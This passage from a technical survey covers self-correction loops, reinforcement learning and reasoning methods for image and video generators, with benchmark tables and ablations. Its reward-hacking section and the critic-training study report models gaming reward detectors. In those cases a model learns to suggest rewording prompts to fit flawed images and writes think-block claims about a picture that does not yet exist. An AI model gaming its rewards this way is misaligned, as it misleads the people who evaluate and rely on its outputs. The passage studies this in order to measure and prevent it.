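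In other ablations, removing the checking step from the training data lowered UniT's OneIG-Bench score from 84.3% to 81.2%. Removing the step that breaks a prompt into smaller goals lowered it to 80.5%, roughly the score of best-of-10. Keeping the irrelevant edits in the data lowered the score as much as removing the checks did. The loop of separate models that made the data still scores slightly higher than UniT, so the advantage of a single model is that it is faster and simpler.

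BAGEL failed at this loop when researchers tried it without the training. Image quality fell quickly as pictures accumulated in the model's context. When the model checked its own images, it often described what the prompt asked for instead of what the image showed.

### Writing between the regions of one image

Most loops check a picture only after it is finished. *Thinking-while-Generating* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks it earlier. The system divides a picture into three parts, from top to bottom, and Janus-Pro-7B writes a short description before it draws each part. It bases each description on the prompt, its earlier descriptions and the parts already drawn. Because Janus-Pro draws an image as a sequence of tokens, the system can insert the new text at the front of the sequence and leave the finished image tokens in place.

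The model can also give each finished part a score out of 100. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the description and redraws only that part. The table shows T2I-CompBench scores before any training.

| When Janus-Pro writes text | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.6 | 49.4 | 20.6 | 35.6 |
| Before drawing | 65.1 | 51.1 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
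| After drawing, followed by revision | 64.7 | 50.6 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| Between parts | 73.1 | 64.8 | 22.0 | 48.2 |
| Between parts, with one round of redrawing | 73.9 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 52.0 |
| Between parts, with two rounds of redrawing | 73.7 | 66.0 | 24.4 | 51.7 |

Writing a description between drawing one part of the picture and the next greatly improved colour and texture but hardly changed spatial relations. One round of redrawing helped, but a second added nothing. The counting score fell from 41.3 to 36.6, perhaps because each description covers one part while a count applies to the whole picture. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needs to see the parts it has drawn. Three short descriptions written in advance might do as well, but Guo and colleagues did not test that.

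Training narrows the gap. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the system scored 82.5 for colour, 34.1 for spatial relations and 61.9 for counting. T2I-R1, which starts from the same Janus-Pro model but reasons only before drawing, scored 81.3, 33.8 and 61.0. A large difference remains only on complex prompts, where the system scored 53.6 and T2I-R1 scored 39.9. Including more examples of criticism and revision in fine-tuning lowered the scores, because the model wrote longer text and began correcting things that were already right.

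### When another round makes the picture worse

Unnecessary correction also explains why the same loop can help one model and harm another. *Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 puzzles whose answers are pictures, such as the missing cell of a pattern or the next scene in a sequence. The researchers used 200 of them to compare drawing directly with two alternatives: writing out the answer before drawing, and correcting the picture over one or two rounds. A language model graded each picture out of 100, and its grades correlated well with human ratings (0.77). The table shows how each method changed the score relative to drawing directly, with 95% confidence intervals.

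| Method | BAGEL | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning first | +6.1 (3.3 to 9.0) | +7.4 (2.8 to 12.0) |
| One round of self-correction | +3.7 (1.3 to 6.3) | +7.0 (2.6 to 11.2) |
| Two rounds of self-correction | −3.2 (−5.9 to −0.6) | +9.4 (5.4 to 13.4) |

After the second round, BAGEL scored lower than it did without checking its work. Gemini reached its highest score after the second round, but the interval overlaps the one for written reasoning, so checking and redrawing may be no better than reasoning before drawing.

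A little arithmetic shows how a loop can go wrong. Let p be the share of images that are correct before a round. The critic flags a share d of the wrong images, and the editor repairs a flagged wrong image with probability q. The critic also flags a share f of the correct images, and the editor spoils each of those with probability b. After the round, the share of correct images is

p′ = p + (1 − p) · d · q − p · f · b

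Suppose 65% of images are correct at first (p = 0.65), the critic flags 80% of the wrong ones (d = 0.8), and redrawing a flagged image fixes 30% of wrong images (q = 0.3) and spoils 30% of correct ones (b = 0.3). If the critic also flags 20% of correct images (f = 0.2), one round raises the share of correct images to 69.5%. If it flags half of them (f = 0.5), the share falls to about 64%, even though the critic finds just as many real errors. If these rates stay constant over repeated rounds, the share settles at dq / (dq + fb), which is 80% in the first case and about 62% in the second. False alarms matter more as the generator improves, because there are more correct images to spoil.

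Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured several of these quantities in *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation*, using a benchmark of 670 prompt-image pairs, 448 of which don't match. The diagnosis score is the share of pairs that a critic judges correctly, and for a mismatch the critic must also explain the error. The repair score is the share of the original error that disappears after an editor follows the critic's instruction, and it is negative if the edit increases the error.

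| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2, own editor | 0.51 | −0.19 |
| BAGEL, own editor | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ThinkGen, own editor | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.80 | 0.65 |

BAGEL is poor at both. ThinkGen diagnoses errors as well as Gemini 3 Pro but repairs far less, so a good critic isn't enough.

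Training the critic on diagnosis alone can make repair worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B only for correct verdicts, its diagnosis score rose from 0.72 to 0.81, but its repair score fell from 0.38 to 0.29. The model had learned to suggest rewording the prompt to fit the flawed picture. A second reward, which scored the edited picture against the original prompt, fixed this and raised the repair score to 0.47.

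The researchers also ran full loops on GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with 280 prompts. Every loop used Qwen-Image to generate the first picture and Qwen-Image-Edit to edit it.

| Critic | No edits | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the editor gets the original prompt again | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with both rewards | 0.654 | 0.704 | 0.714 |

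Wang and colleagues attribute the untrained critic's decline to false alarms, which fits the arithmetic above. The decline also speeds up, with four correct images lost in the first round and 19 in the second. With constant rates, each change would be smaller than the last, so the pictures must have become harder to judge or easier to spoil after the first edit. This drift probably caused the problem when BAGEL corrected itself twice.

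Even the trained critic stopped helping after two rounds, and a third round scored 0.700. One round of trained correction beat best-of-N with three to six images, which scored between 0.671 and 0.686, but it beat the best of these by only five images out of 280.

The editor also limits what a correct instruction can achieve. Liu and colleagues had the language model Qwen3.5 solve their picture puzzles in writing and passed its answers to two image models. Emu3.5's score rose from 32.8 to 46.2, while Qwen-Image-Edit's went from 37.3 to 36.4, not a significant change. Giving the models the correct answers raised Emu3.5's score by 19.3 points but Qwen-Image-Edit's by only 1.8, with an interval that includes zero. Qwen-Image-Edit did well in the GenEval++ loops, so an editor that handles concrete changes to a photo can still fail to draw the solution to a puzzle.

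### Pictures as steps towards an answer

In all these experiments, the picture is the final output. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (not the Yu who led the editing study), tested whether a generated picture can be a step towards a written answer, like a line of working in a chain of thought. A vision-language model reads a question about an image and writes a hint describing a helpful picture, such as an enlarged view of one panel. A generator draws this helper picture, and the model answers using both the original and the helper.

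The helper usually made the answers worse. Across 13 combinations of language model and generator on ten tasks, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on average and was lower in 106 of 130 comparisons. BAGEL, which can serve as both language model and generator, did worse on eight of the ten tasks. The consistent exception was judging whether an object would fit in a given place, where 12 of the 13 combinations improved, some by more than 20 points. In that task, drawing the object in place shows the situation being judged.

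When the researchers labelled a sample of failures, 66% began with a bad hint, 28% with a bad picture and 6% with an error in the final answer. Bad pictures were the main cause on charts and on VSTAR, a test about small objects in large photographs. In a controlled test on 191 VSTAR questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.2% with the hint alone, 58.6% with the hint and a second copy of the photo, and 49.7% with the hint and a generated helper picture. On the 43 questions where the hint asked for a crop or an enlargement, the model scored 72.1% with the region cut from the real photo and 51.2% with the generated version. The generator redraws the region and can change the detail the question asks about. In one example, it turned a small blue stool into a large white one.

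Yu and colleagues then let the generator edit its own helper up to ten times, following the same hint each time. This tests repeated drawing without a critic, so the loop is weaker than UniT's.

| Edits | Charts (ChartQAPro) | Mathematics (MathVista) | Robotics scenes (ERQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 67.7% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 65.9% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 66.4% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 45.5% |

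The chart and mathematics scores stayed below their starting points at every number of edits tested. The gain on ERQA is 12 questions out of 400 and may be chance, since the score rose and fell as the number of edits increased. Ten edits take about eight minutes per question. In a separate run, ordinary written reasoning raised the same model's chart score by 15.8 points and its mathematics score by 2.5, but lowered its ERQA score by 7.6.

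Better generators would probably recover only part of the loss. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B a correct helper picture, its accuracy rose by 2.5 points on jigsaws, 5.1 on mazes and 2.1 on multi-step questions.

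## Training experiments: reinforcement learning on image generators

Reinforcement learning uses extra compute once, during training, so that the model generates better images on the first attempt, while most of the methods described so far use extra compute for every request. Reinforcement learning changes the token probabilities in an autoregressive generator, as it did in R1, and the denoising steps in a flow model.

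### Training a plan and a picture together

T2I-R1, the generator from the substitution experiments, is built on Janus-Pro-7B, which generates both text and images as tokens. The T2I-R1 paper treats the image tokens as a second chain of thought, because the model generates each patch based on the earlier ones. During training, the model writes several plans for each prompt and generates an image from each plan. Reward models score the finished images, and GRPO uses the scores to raise or lower the probability of every token in each plan and its image.

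The reward is the average of three models' scores. A preference model, trained on people's rankings of images, rates how appealing the image is and how well it matches the prompt. An object detector checks which objects are present, how many there are and where they are. A visual question-answering model answers questions such as "a red dog?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

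Training raised the WISE score from 0.35 to 0.54, though the chemistry score rose only from 0.26 to 0.30. *T2I-R1* also reports results from training only one part of the output. In the table, the attribute column is the average of T2I-CompBench's colour, shape and texture scores, and the Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images in a set.

| What training changed | Attributes | WISE: culture | WISE: time and space | WISE: science | Vendi score |
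|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Janus-Pro) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 7.0 |
| The written plan | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 8.2 |
| The image tokens, with no plan | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 6.3 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 8.2 |

Either kind of training is enough for colours, shapes and textures, and combining them adds about a point. The plan matters on WISE, which is consistent with the substitution experiments.

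The attribute gains may also be partly specific to T2I-CompBench, because it uses vision models to check much the same things as the reward. *From "What" to "How"* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports GenEval scores of 0.79 for T2I-R1 and 0.80 for Janus-Pro without the reinforcement learning.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raised Show-o's GenEval score in the search experiments, needs less computation than GRPO because it learns from a fixed set of good and bad images, while GRPO keeps generating new ones as the model changes. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo et al., 2025) compared the two on Janus-Pro. Both methods used the same 5,600 T2I-CompBench prompts, the same reward models and four images per prompt, of which DPO learned from the best and worst.

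The researchers then tested both on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts are long and detailed, and on GenEval's short templates. The table averages the results over five reward models for T2I-CompBench and four for GenEval.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, like the training prompts | 38.6 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| GenEval, unlike the training prompts | 78.0 | 79.7 | 78.5 |

DPO did better on the kind of prompt used in training, and GRPO did better on the other kind. More importantly, neither method transferred much. GRPO gained about 12 points on T2I-CompBench and less than two on GenEval. With a preference model as the reward, DPO ended slightly below the untrained model on GenEval, and its counting score fell from 54 to 48.

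DPO's lead over GRPO was widest, at 7.8 points, when the reward came from T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools. Repeating DPO for several rounds raised the T2I-CompBench score further but eventually lowered the GenEval score. GRPO also began to overfit when Tong and colleagues used too many images per prompt.

### Training the text and the denoising steps

BAGEL is harder to train in this way because it generates its reasoning as tokens but its images with a flow model. *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains both parts at once by treating the reasoning and the denoising as one sequence of decisions. A reward model gives each finished image one score, which sets the advantage for all the reasoning tokens and randomized denoising steps that led to it.

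One study fine-tuned BAGEL on better images, then compared several kinds of reinforcement learning. Its own alignment test has 150 prompts, and a vision-language model marks each image against a list of specific requirements.

| Training, with written reasoning on | Alignment test | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the text | 0.808 | 0.88 |
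| Plus reinforcement learning on the denoising steps | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on both | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Joint training beat the better of the two partial methods by about two points on each test. Training only the denoising steps, with no written reasoning, also reached 0.88 on GenEval, so most of the improvement on that test doesn't require it.

A weakness of all these methods is that they reward the finished picture without checking the reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can produce a good image despite flawed reasoning and still earn the full reward. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it. In the think block, the model writes that the picture already shows this accurately and needs no changes, although no picture exists yet. The description after the think block is sensible and the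 image is good, so training reinforces the useless comment along with everything else.

R1's training did not score the quality of the reasoning either, but a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually leads to a wrong answer. A renderer needs only a good description, so the reward does less to correct the reasoning before it.

Yan and colleagues scored the text separately. Their system, CoR-Painter, first writes layout constraints and then a description. A language model answers questions about the prompt's objects, counts and relations using only the written text, and the share of correct answers becomes part of the text's reward. The image tokens get a different reward for following the description, and both parts get a shared reward for matching the prompt. CoR-Painter scored 0.87 on GenEval, against 0.79 for T2I-R1, which uses the same base model. That comparison doesn't isolate the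 effect of the text reward, because CoR-Painter also changes the reasoning format.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A model might do better to reason without words if words are a poor way to tell a renderer what to draw. Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models*, built a version of BAGEL, called LARC, that mixes ordinary text with hidden steps. In a hidden step, the network uses its last internal state, a long list of numbers, as its next input instead of choosing a word. The image part of the model can use these states directly.

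Hidden steps cause two problems for reinforcement learning. They are deterministic, so repeated attempts would all be the same, and nobody can look at a list of numbers and judge whether it is good reasoning. Jeon and colleagues solved the first by keeping short passages of sampled text between the hidden steps. For the second, they used training data that pairs each prompt with a target image, and asked how much the reasoning helps a frozen copy of the model to predict that image:

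reward = (prediction error without the reasoning) − (prediction error with the reasoning)

Both predictions start from the same noise. If the error is 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.27 with it, the reward is 0.03. A second term rewards hidden steps that differ from one another, because they otherwise tend to become identical. The method doesn't use a judge to score generated images, which removes one opportunity for verifier hacking, but it needs a target image for every training prompt.

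| Version of BAGEL | GenEval | OneIG-Bench | MIRA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.76 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned to reason in words | 0.82 | 0.79 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuned to reason in hidden states | 0.83 | 0.81 | 9.7 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 11.7 |

Jeon and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning in the same continuous space that the image part of the model uses. On the two image benchmarks, reasoning in hidden states scored only one or two points higher than reasoning in words before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added five or six points. The version that reasons in words never got reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the final lead comes from hidden states.

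LARC's scores kept rising as the researchers allowed more hidden steps at test time, and it beat best-of-N with the same compute on image generation, editing and visual reasoning. Longer written reasoning has not had this effect for images. LARC scored 0.866 on OneIG-Bench, slightly above the 0.843 that UniT, a version of BAGEL trained to check and redraw its work, reached with ten images.

### Training a model to look things up

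Reinforcement learning on a planner's reasoning won't teach it facts it lacks, such as the name of a subject missing from its training data. *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to search the web before it writes the prompt for a separate image generator. The model can search for text and images and read web pages, and it gives the generator a detailed prompt with reference images.

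The model first learned from 10,000 examples of searches by Gemini 3 Pro, then trained with GRPO on 6,000 more prompts while the generator, Qwen-Image, stayed fixed. Rewarding only the picture gave a noisy signal, because Qwen-Image often fails even with correct information. Half the reward therefore comes from the image and half from a judgment of whether the written prompt contains the information the generator needs.

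Feng and colleagues tested each stage on KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts that depend on outside facts.

| System | KnowGen score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone | 15.0 |
| With an untrained search model | 22.9 |
| With a search model trained on examples | 28.2 |
| Plus GRPO, image reward only | 29.6 |
| Plus GRPO, text reward only | 29.4 |
| Plus GRPO, both rewards | 31.5 |

Reinforcement learning contributed about 3 of the 16.5 points, and access to search and the worked examples contributed the rest. The language model GPT-4.1 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, which probably favours the versions trained with GRPO.

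The search model's skill carries over to other generators without further training. It raised the score of Seedream 4.5, a proprietary generator, from 31.0 to 47.3, but that of Nano Banana Pro, which can already search for text, only from 50.4 to 53.3. On WISE, it raised Qwen-Image's score from 0.62 to 0.77, with the largest gain in chemistry (0.40 to 0.75), where T2I-R1's training had done little.

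### Flow-GRPO and its successors

In the work above, much of the benefit comes from better text. Flow-GRPO leaves the text unchanged and uses the random sampler derived earlier to train the denoising steps. Liu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Training on other rewards raised accuracy at rendering text in images from 0.59 to 0.92 and the PickScore from 21.7 to 23.3.

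In their survey, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that have since built on this method. TreeGRPO, a branching method that divides credit among denoising steps, trains 2.4 times as fast. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.97 after 3,800 training steps for TempFlow-GRPO, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Another method, AWM, matches Flow-GRPO's scores 8 to 24 times as fast.

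On the harder GenEval2, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports scores of 12.4% for the same base model, 39.9% after training with Flow-GRPO and 48.1% after training with its own method. Both methods used a combination of several rewards.

### What the trained model could already do

The rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could come from sharpening, unlocking or both. Zhang and Liu tested this in November 2026 by comparing the public Flow-GRPO model with its base model, one skill at a time. They tested both models on GenEval's own 553 prompts. Flow-GRPO's training set, which has 33,199 prompts once duplicates are removed, contains none of these. Each model generated 32 images per prompt from the same 32 seeds.

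An image counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, a stricter rule than GenEval's own. The test for each skill was how many samples the base model needs before its pass@k, the chance of at least one correct image in k samples, equals the trained model's success rate with a single image. A skill was classed as sharpened if 32 or fewer samples were enough and training raised pass@32 by no more than 0.02, as unlocked if 32 samples were not enough, and as mixed otherwise.

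| Skill | pass@1, base → trained | pass@32, base → trained | Base samples worth one trained sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 4 | Sharpened |
| Two objects | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 10 | Sharpened |
| Counting | 0.55 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 8 | Sharpened |
| Colours | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 5 | Sharpened |
| Two coloured objects | 0.37 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 8 | Mixed |
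| Spatial relations | 0.16 → 0.94 | 0.69 → 1.00 | More than 128 | Unlocked |
| All prompts | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 31 | |

The overall figure of 31 samples isn't typical of any one skill. On four of the skills, the base model could already produce a correct image for 347 of 353 prompts, and training made correct images common. That left only six prompts for training to unlock, so the audit can't rule out that reinforcement learning would unlock counting in a weaker model.

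On spatial relations, by contrast, the base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts. The trained model solved all 31, with a mean success rate of 0.93. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 samples per prompt from the base model, 11 relation prompts still had no correct image. The trained model solved those 11 with a mean success rate of 0.92.

A further check supports the view that training taught the model something new about relations. After training, relation prompts scored between 0.91 and 0.97 whether the base model had solved them 0, 1–2, 3–8 or 9–16 times in 32 tries. On the other skills, scores depended strongly on the base model's success, rising from 0.31 for prompts it never solved to 0.93 for those it solved 9–16 times. If training only made existing successes more common, relation prompts should show the same dependence.

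The second check separates drawing the objects from arranging them. On the 31 unsolved prompts, the base model drew both objects in 28% of 128 samples, but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly 98% of the time. For "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually drew a dog wearing the tie.

### How much selection would recover

Zhang and Liu also calculated how much of the training gain could be recovered by best-of-N sampling from the base model, using the detector from the training reward to pick the image.

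| Images drawn per prompt | All skills | Spatial relations | The other five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 26% | 76% |
| 8 | 73% | 41% | 90% |
| 32 | 85% | 63% | 97% |

Spatial relations account for 35% of the total gain. Drawing eight samples per request recovers nine-tenths of the remaining gain, but uses eight times as much sampling compute.

These percentages assume that the same detector selects the images and scores the test, so it never picks a wrong image when a right one is available. They also depend on the detector's errors. It rejects some good images, such as the toy that the base model draws for "a purple bear", and nobody rated the images by eye.

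### One training group by hand

The model needed training on other prompts to learn relations such as "left of", because a GRPO group for a relation prompt may contain no correct image. The base model never solved "a cup left of an umbrella" in 32 tries and solved it 4 times in 128. At the second rate, a group of 24 images for a similar training prompt would contain no correct one 47% of the time.

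For such prompts, an image earns a reward of 1 if both objects appear once in the requested arrangement, 0.75 if they appear in another arrangement, 1/3 if one object is missing or doubled, and 0 or less for worse errors. On the 31 unsolved prompts, about 28% of the base model's images contained both objects, or roughly 7 out of 24. Suppose that 10 of the other 17 have one object missing or doubled, and that the remaining 7 have worse errors and score 0.

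| Image contains | Reward | Images, no success | Advantage | Images, one success | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects, arranged as asked | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | +2.07 |
| Both objects, arranged otherwise | 0.75 | 7 | +1.37 | 6 | +1.25 |
| One object missing or doubled | 0.33 | 10 | −0.08 | 10 | −0.11 |
| More errors | 0 | 7 | −1.25 | 7 | −1.21 |

In the group with no success, the mean reward is 0.358 and the standard deviation is 0.287, so an image with the cup on the wrong side gets an advantage of (0.75 − 0.358) / 0.287 = +1.37. The update makes that wrong layout more likely, which teaches the model to draw both objects but not where to put them. Even in a group with one correct image, the six wrong layouts together get 3.6 times as much positive advantage as the correct one.

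The signal is clean only when the model draws both objects nearly every time and arranges them correctly in some of its images. In a group of 24 images with 12 right and 12 wrong arrangements, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Many relation prompts already partly met this condition. When the base model drew both objects for an "above" prompt, it arranged them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 21% for "left of" and "right of". Relation prompts also made up 41% of the training samples. Learning from successes on the easier prompts could then have improved results on the others through the shared weights, as Zhang and Liu propose.

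### Sharpening comes first

Zhang and Liu also trained their own models on one GPU, with groups of eight, to see when each kind of gain appears. These models saw only 60 of GenEval's 80 object types in training. A run on all skills with 14,000 images raised pass@1 from 0.51 to 0.56 on the official prompts it had not trained on, about the same gain as drawing one extra sample from the base model. Almost no previously unsolved prompt became reliably solvable.

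A second run used only relation prompts. After 26,000 images, the gain was still equivalent to drawing only one or two extra samples. After 78,000, pass@1 on prompts with two familiar objects had risen from 0.17 to 0.53, and the model solved 11 of the 13 previously unsolved prompts at least three times in 32 tries. On previously unsolved prompts with at least one unfamiliar object, the mean success rate was only 0.13, compared with 0.45 for familiar objects. Training on another 17,000 images changed little.

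Training on the exact prompt made no visible difference, but practising with its objects did. The model therefore seems to learn to place particular objects and slowly extend this to others, rather than learning the word "left" all at once. Each run used one training seed, so the size of the gap between practised and new objects is uncertain.

The audit also covered a Flow-GRPO model trained to draw written text, and both effects appeared there. Its pass@1 rose from 0.19 to 0.64, a score the base model needs 12 samples to match. It also correctly drew 37 of the 42 phrases that the base model misspelled in all 32 tries. pass@32 rose most for long phrases, where the base model had the most room to improve.

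### The same dispute about language models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that current methods don't. It found that models trained with checkable rewards reasoned in ways their base models already could, and that the range of problems they could solve often shrank as training went on. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new reasoning patterns.

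Zhang and Liu cite ProRL, which reports the opposite after longer training. A 2026 paper is titled *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*.

Zhang and Liu point out that both sides of the disagreement about text measured whole benchmarks. In their image model, one training run sharpened some skills and unlocked another, and the overall average hides the difference. The same thing could explain part of that disagreement, but a flow model isn't enough evidence for that, because it doesn't control its own noise as a language model does. The result also depends on the length of training. If Zhang and Liu had stopped their relation run after 26,000 images, they would have found little besides sharpening.

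### Reward hacking

The skill that training unlocked depends on a detector, and a model can also learn to raise its detector score in ways that make its pictures worse. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty limits this. Liu and colleagues also released a version trained without the penalty, and Zhang and Liu audited it the same way.

The overall scores are almost identical, 0.92 without the penalty and 0.91 with it, but the images differ. Without the penalty, every image has the same pale background, and different seeds give nearly the same composition. Some prompts now satisfy the detector for the first time, including "a purple bear", which went from 0 correct images in 32 to all 32 because the model now draws an animal. Other prompts did much worse, such as "a white sandwich", which succeeded 9 times in 32 with the base model, 27 times with the penalty and once without it. Ten prompts fell more than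 0.1 below the base model without the penalty, compared with one prompt with it. This kind of damage doesn't show up in a benchmark average because the gains and losses cancel out.

Liu and colleagues found in their work on UniGRPO that the penalty is weak at denoising steps with a lot of added noise, since it divides by the noise variance, and that training can exploit those steps. With the standard penalty, grid-like patterns appeared in their images by training step 250. With no penalty, the reward on new prompts rose and then fell while textures became oversaturated. Penalizing changes in the network's predicted direction equally at every denoising step gave stable training and realistic textures. The evidence for this is training curves and sample images.

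UniGRPO also uses GRPO-Guard, which corrects a flaw in how GRPO clips the probability ratio. In a flow model, the average logarithm of that ratio is negative, equal to minus the KL divergence between the old step and the new one. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a move of 0.02, it is −0.02, so a typical sample has a ratio of about 0.98. The upper clipping limit therefore takes effect too late to restrain overconfident updates. GRPO-Guard adds the KL divergence back to the log ratio and evens out the spread across denoising steps. In the survey of flow matching, it reaches Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,860 training steps.

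Combining several rewards is another defence. When T2I-R1 was trained with the question-answering model as its only reward, it scored slightly higher on T2I-CompBench colour than the final system, which used three rewards (0.82 against 0.81). But human raters gave its images 0.22 for visual quality, against 2.06 for the final system. Adding a fourth reward model didn't help further. It lowered the colour score to 0.76 and the spatial score from 0.34 to 0.28.

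### Lost variety

Even with the KL penalty, the trained model's images for one prompt become more alike. Zhang and Liu used a general image-recognition network to measure the distance between pairs of images for the same prompt, and found that it fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. The distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the drop is not just the result of the model making fewer mistakes, which vary in many ways. On relation prompts, the trained model tends to place the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same layout for every seed.

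Written plans seem to protect against this loss of variety, at least in autoregressive models. Training Janus-Pro's image tokens without a plan lowered its Vendi score from 7.0 to 6.3, whereas training with a plan raised it to 8.2. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*. They measured how uncertain the model is about each image token. Adding a plan to Janus-Pro widened the range of this uncertainty, and reinforcement learning then narrowed it again around images with high rewards. Images generated from the same plan got similar rewards, while images from different plans for the same prompt got clearly different rewards. After training, much of the remaining variety probably comes from the plans.

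Song and colleagues also changed GRPO to exclude the 20% of tokens the model is most certain about from the reward updates, and to give a bonus for uncertainty to the 50% it is least certain about. Their version scored higher than earlier methods on T2I-CompBench and WISE. Applying the change to both the plan and the image tokens worked better than applying it to only one of them.

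## Benchmark studies: can a video model solve a problem by showing it?

Using a generated picture as a step towards a written answer usually made the answer worse. Some researchers make a stronger claim for video. Because a video is a sequence, a model could work through a problem in its frames and show the answer in the last one, with no text in between. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this a "chain of frames", by analogy with a language model's chain of thought.

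In most of the tests, a video model gets a written instruction and a picture that becomes the first frame. It then generates a clip of a few seconds, usually without any training on the task.

### One maze, four scores

Mazes are the standard example. The first frame shows white corridors, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt tells the model to slide the red circle along the corridors until it stops on the green one. A program can check the clip by finding the red circle in every frame and comparing its positions with the walls.

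A clip with a small error is harder to score. Suppose the correct route passes through 13 cells, and the moving circle follows it but cuts through one wall, skips four cells, and still ends on the green circle.

| Scoring rule | Score for this clip |
|---|---|
| Check the last frame only | 1 |
| Accept only a path that crosses no wall | 0 |
| Overlap with the correct route | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Goal reached × rules kept | 1 × 0.875 = 0.875 |

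Wiedemer and colleagues require a path that crosses no wall. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, measures overlap, which is the area the two paths share divided by the total area they cover. The product in the last row follows *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Each rule on a checklist scores 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of violations. With four rules and one wall crossing, the average is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4.

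Checking only the last frame is especially risky for video, because a generator that denoises all the frames together can determine the ending before the steps that lead to it. *ViDecide* (2026) tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. When the frames were generated together, 98.2% of clips ended with the boxes in place, but only 50.8% followed every rule along the way. When a model generated the frames one after another, checking the rules as well as the ending lowered the score by only half a point.

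If generating a jointly denoised video does involve a chain of steps, part of that chain probably runs through the denoising. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decoded partly denoised clips and saw several candidate routes through a maze in the early steps, which later converged on one. *VGI-Bench* reports that later denoising steps mostly refine an early guess and rarely correct a wrong one.

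Xu and colleagues (not the Xu of the think-block study) also tested whether a model uses its intermediate pictures. They took a model that alternates text and pictures, trained it on visual puzzles, and then altered its intermediate output. Its score fell from 0.64 to 0.53 when they removed or contradicted the intermediate text, to 0.19 when they added noise to the intermediate pictures, and to 0.10 when they removed the pictures. The pictures mattered more than the text here, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model never saw noisy or missing pictures in training. The experiment didn't include a video model.

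### Veo 3 against Veo 2

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3, released in July 2025, on 62 tasks, such as outlining objects, simulating buoyancy and sorting numbers. They generated 12 clips per task and judged for themselves which ones succeeded. They took any success rate above zero, even one clip in 12, to suggest that the model can do the task, and a rate near 1 to mean that it does so reliably.

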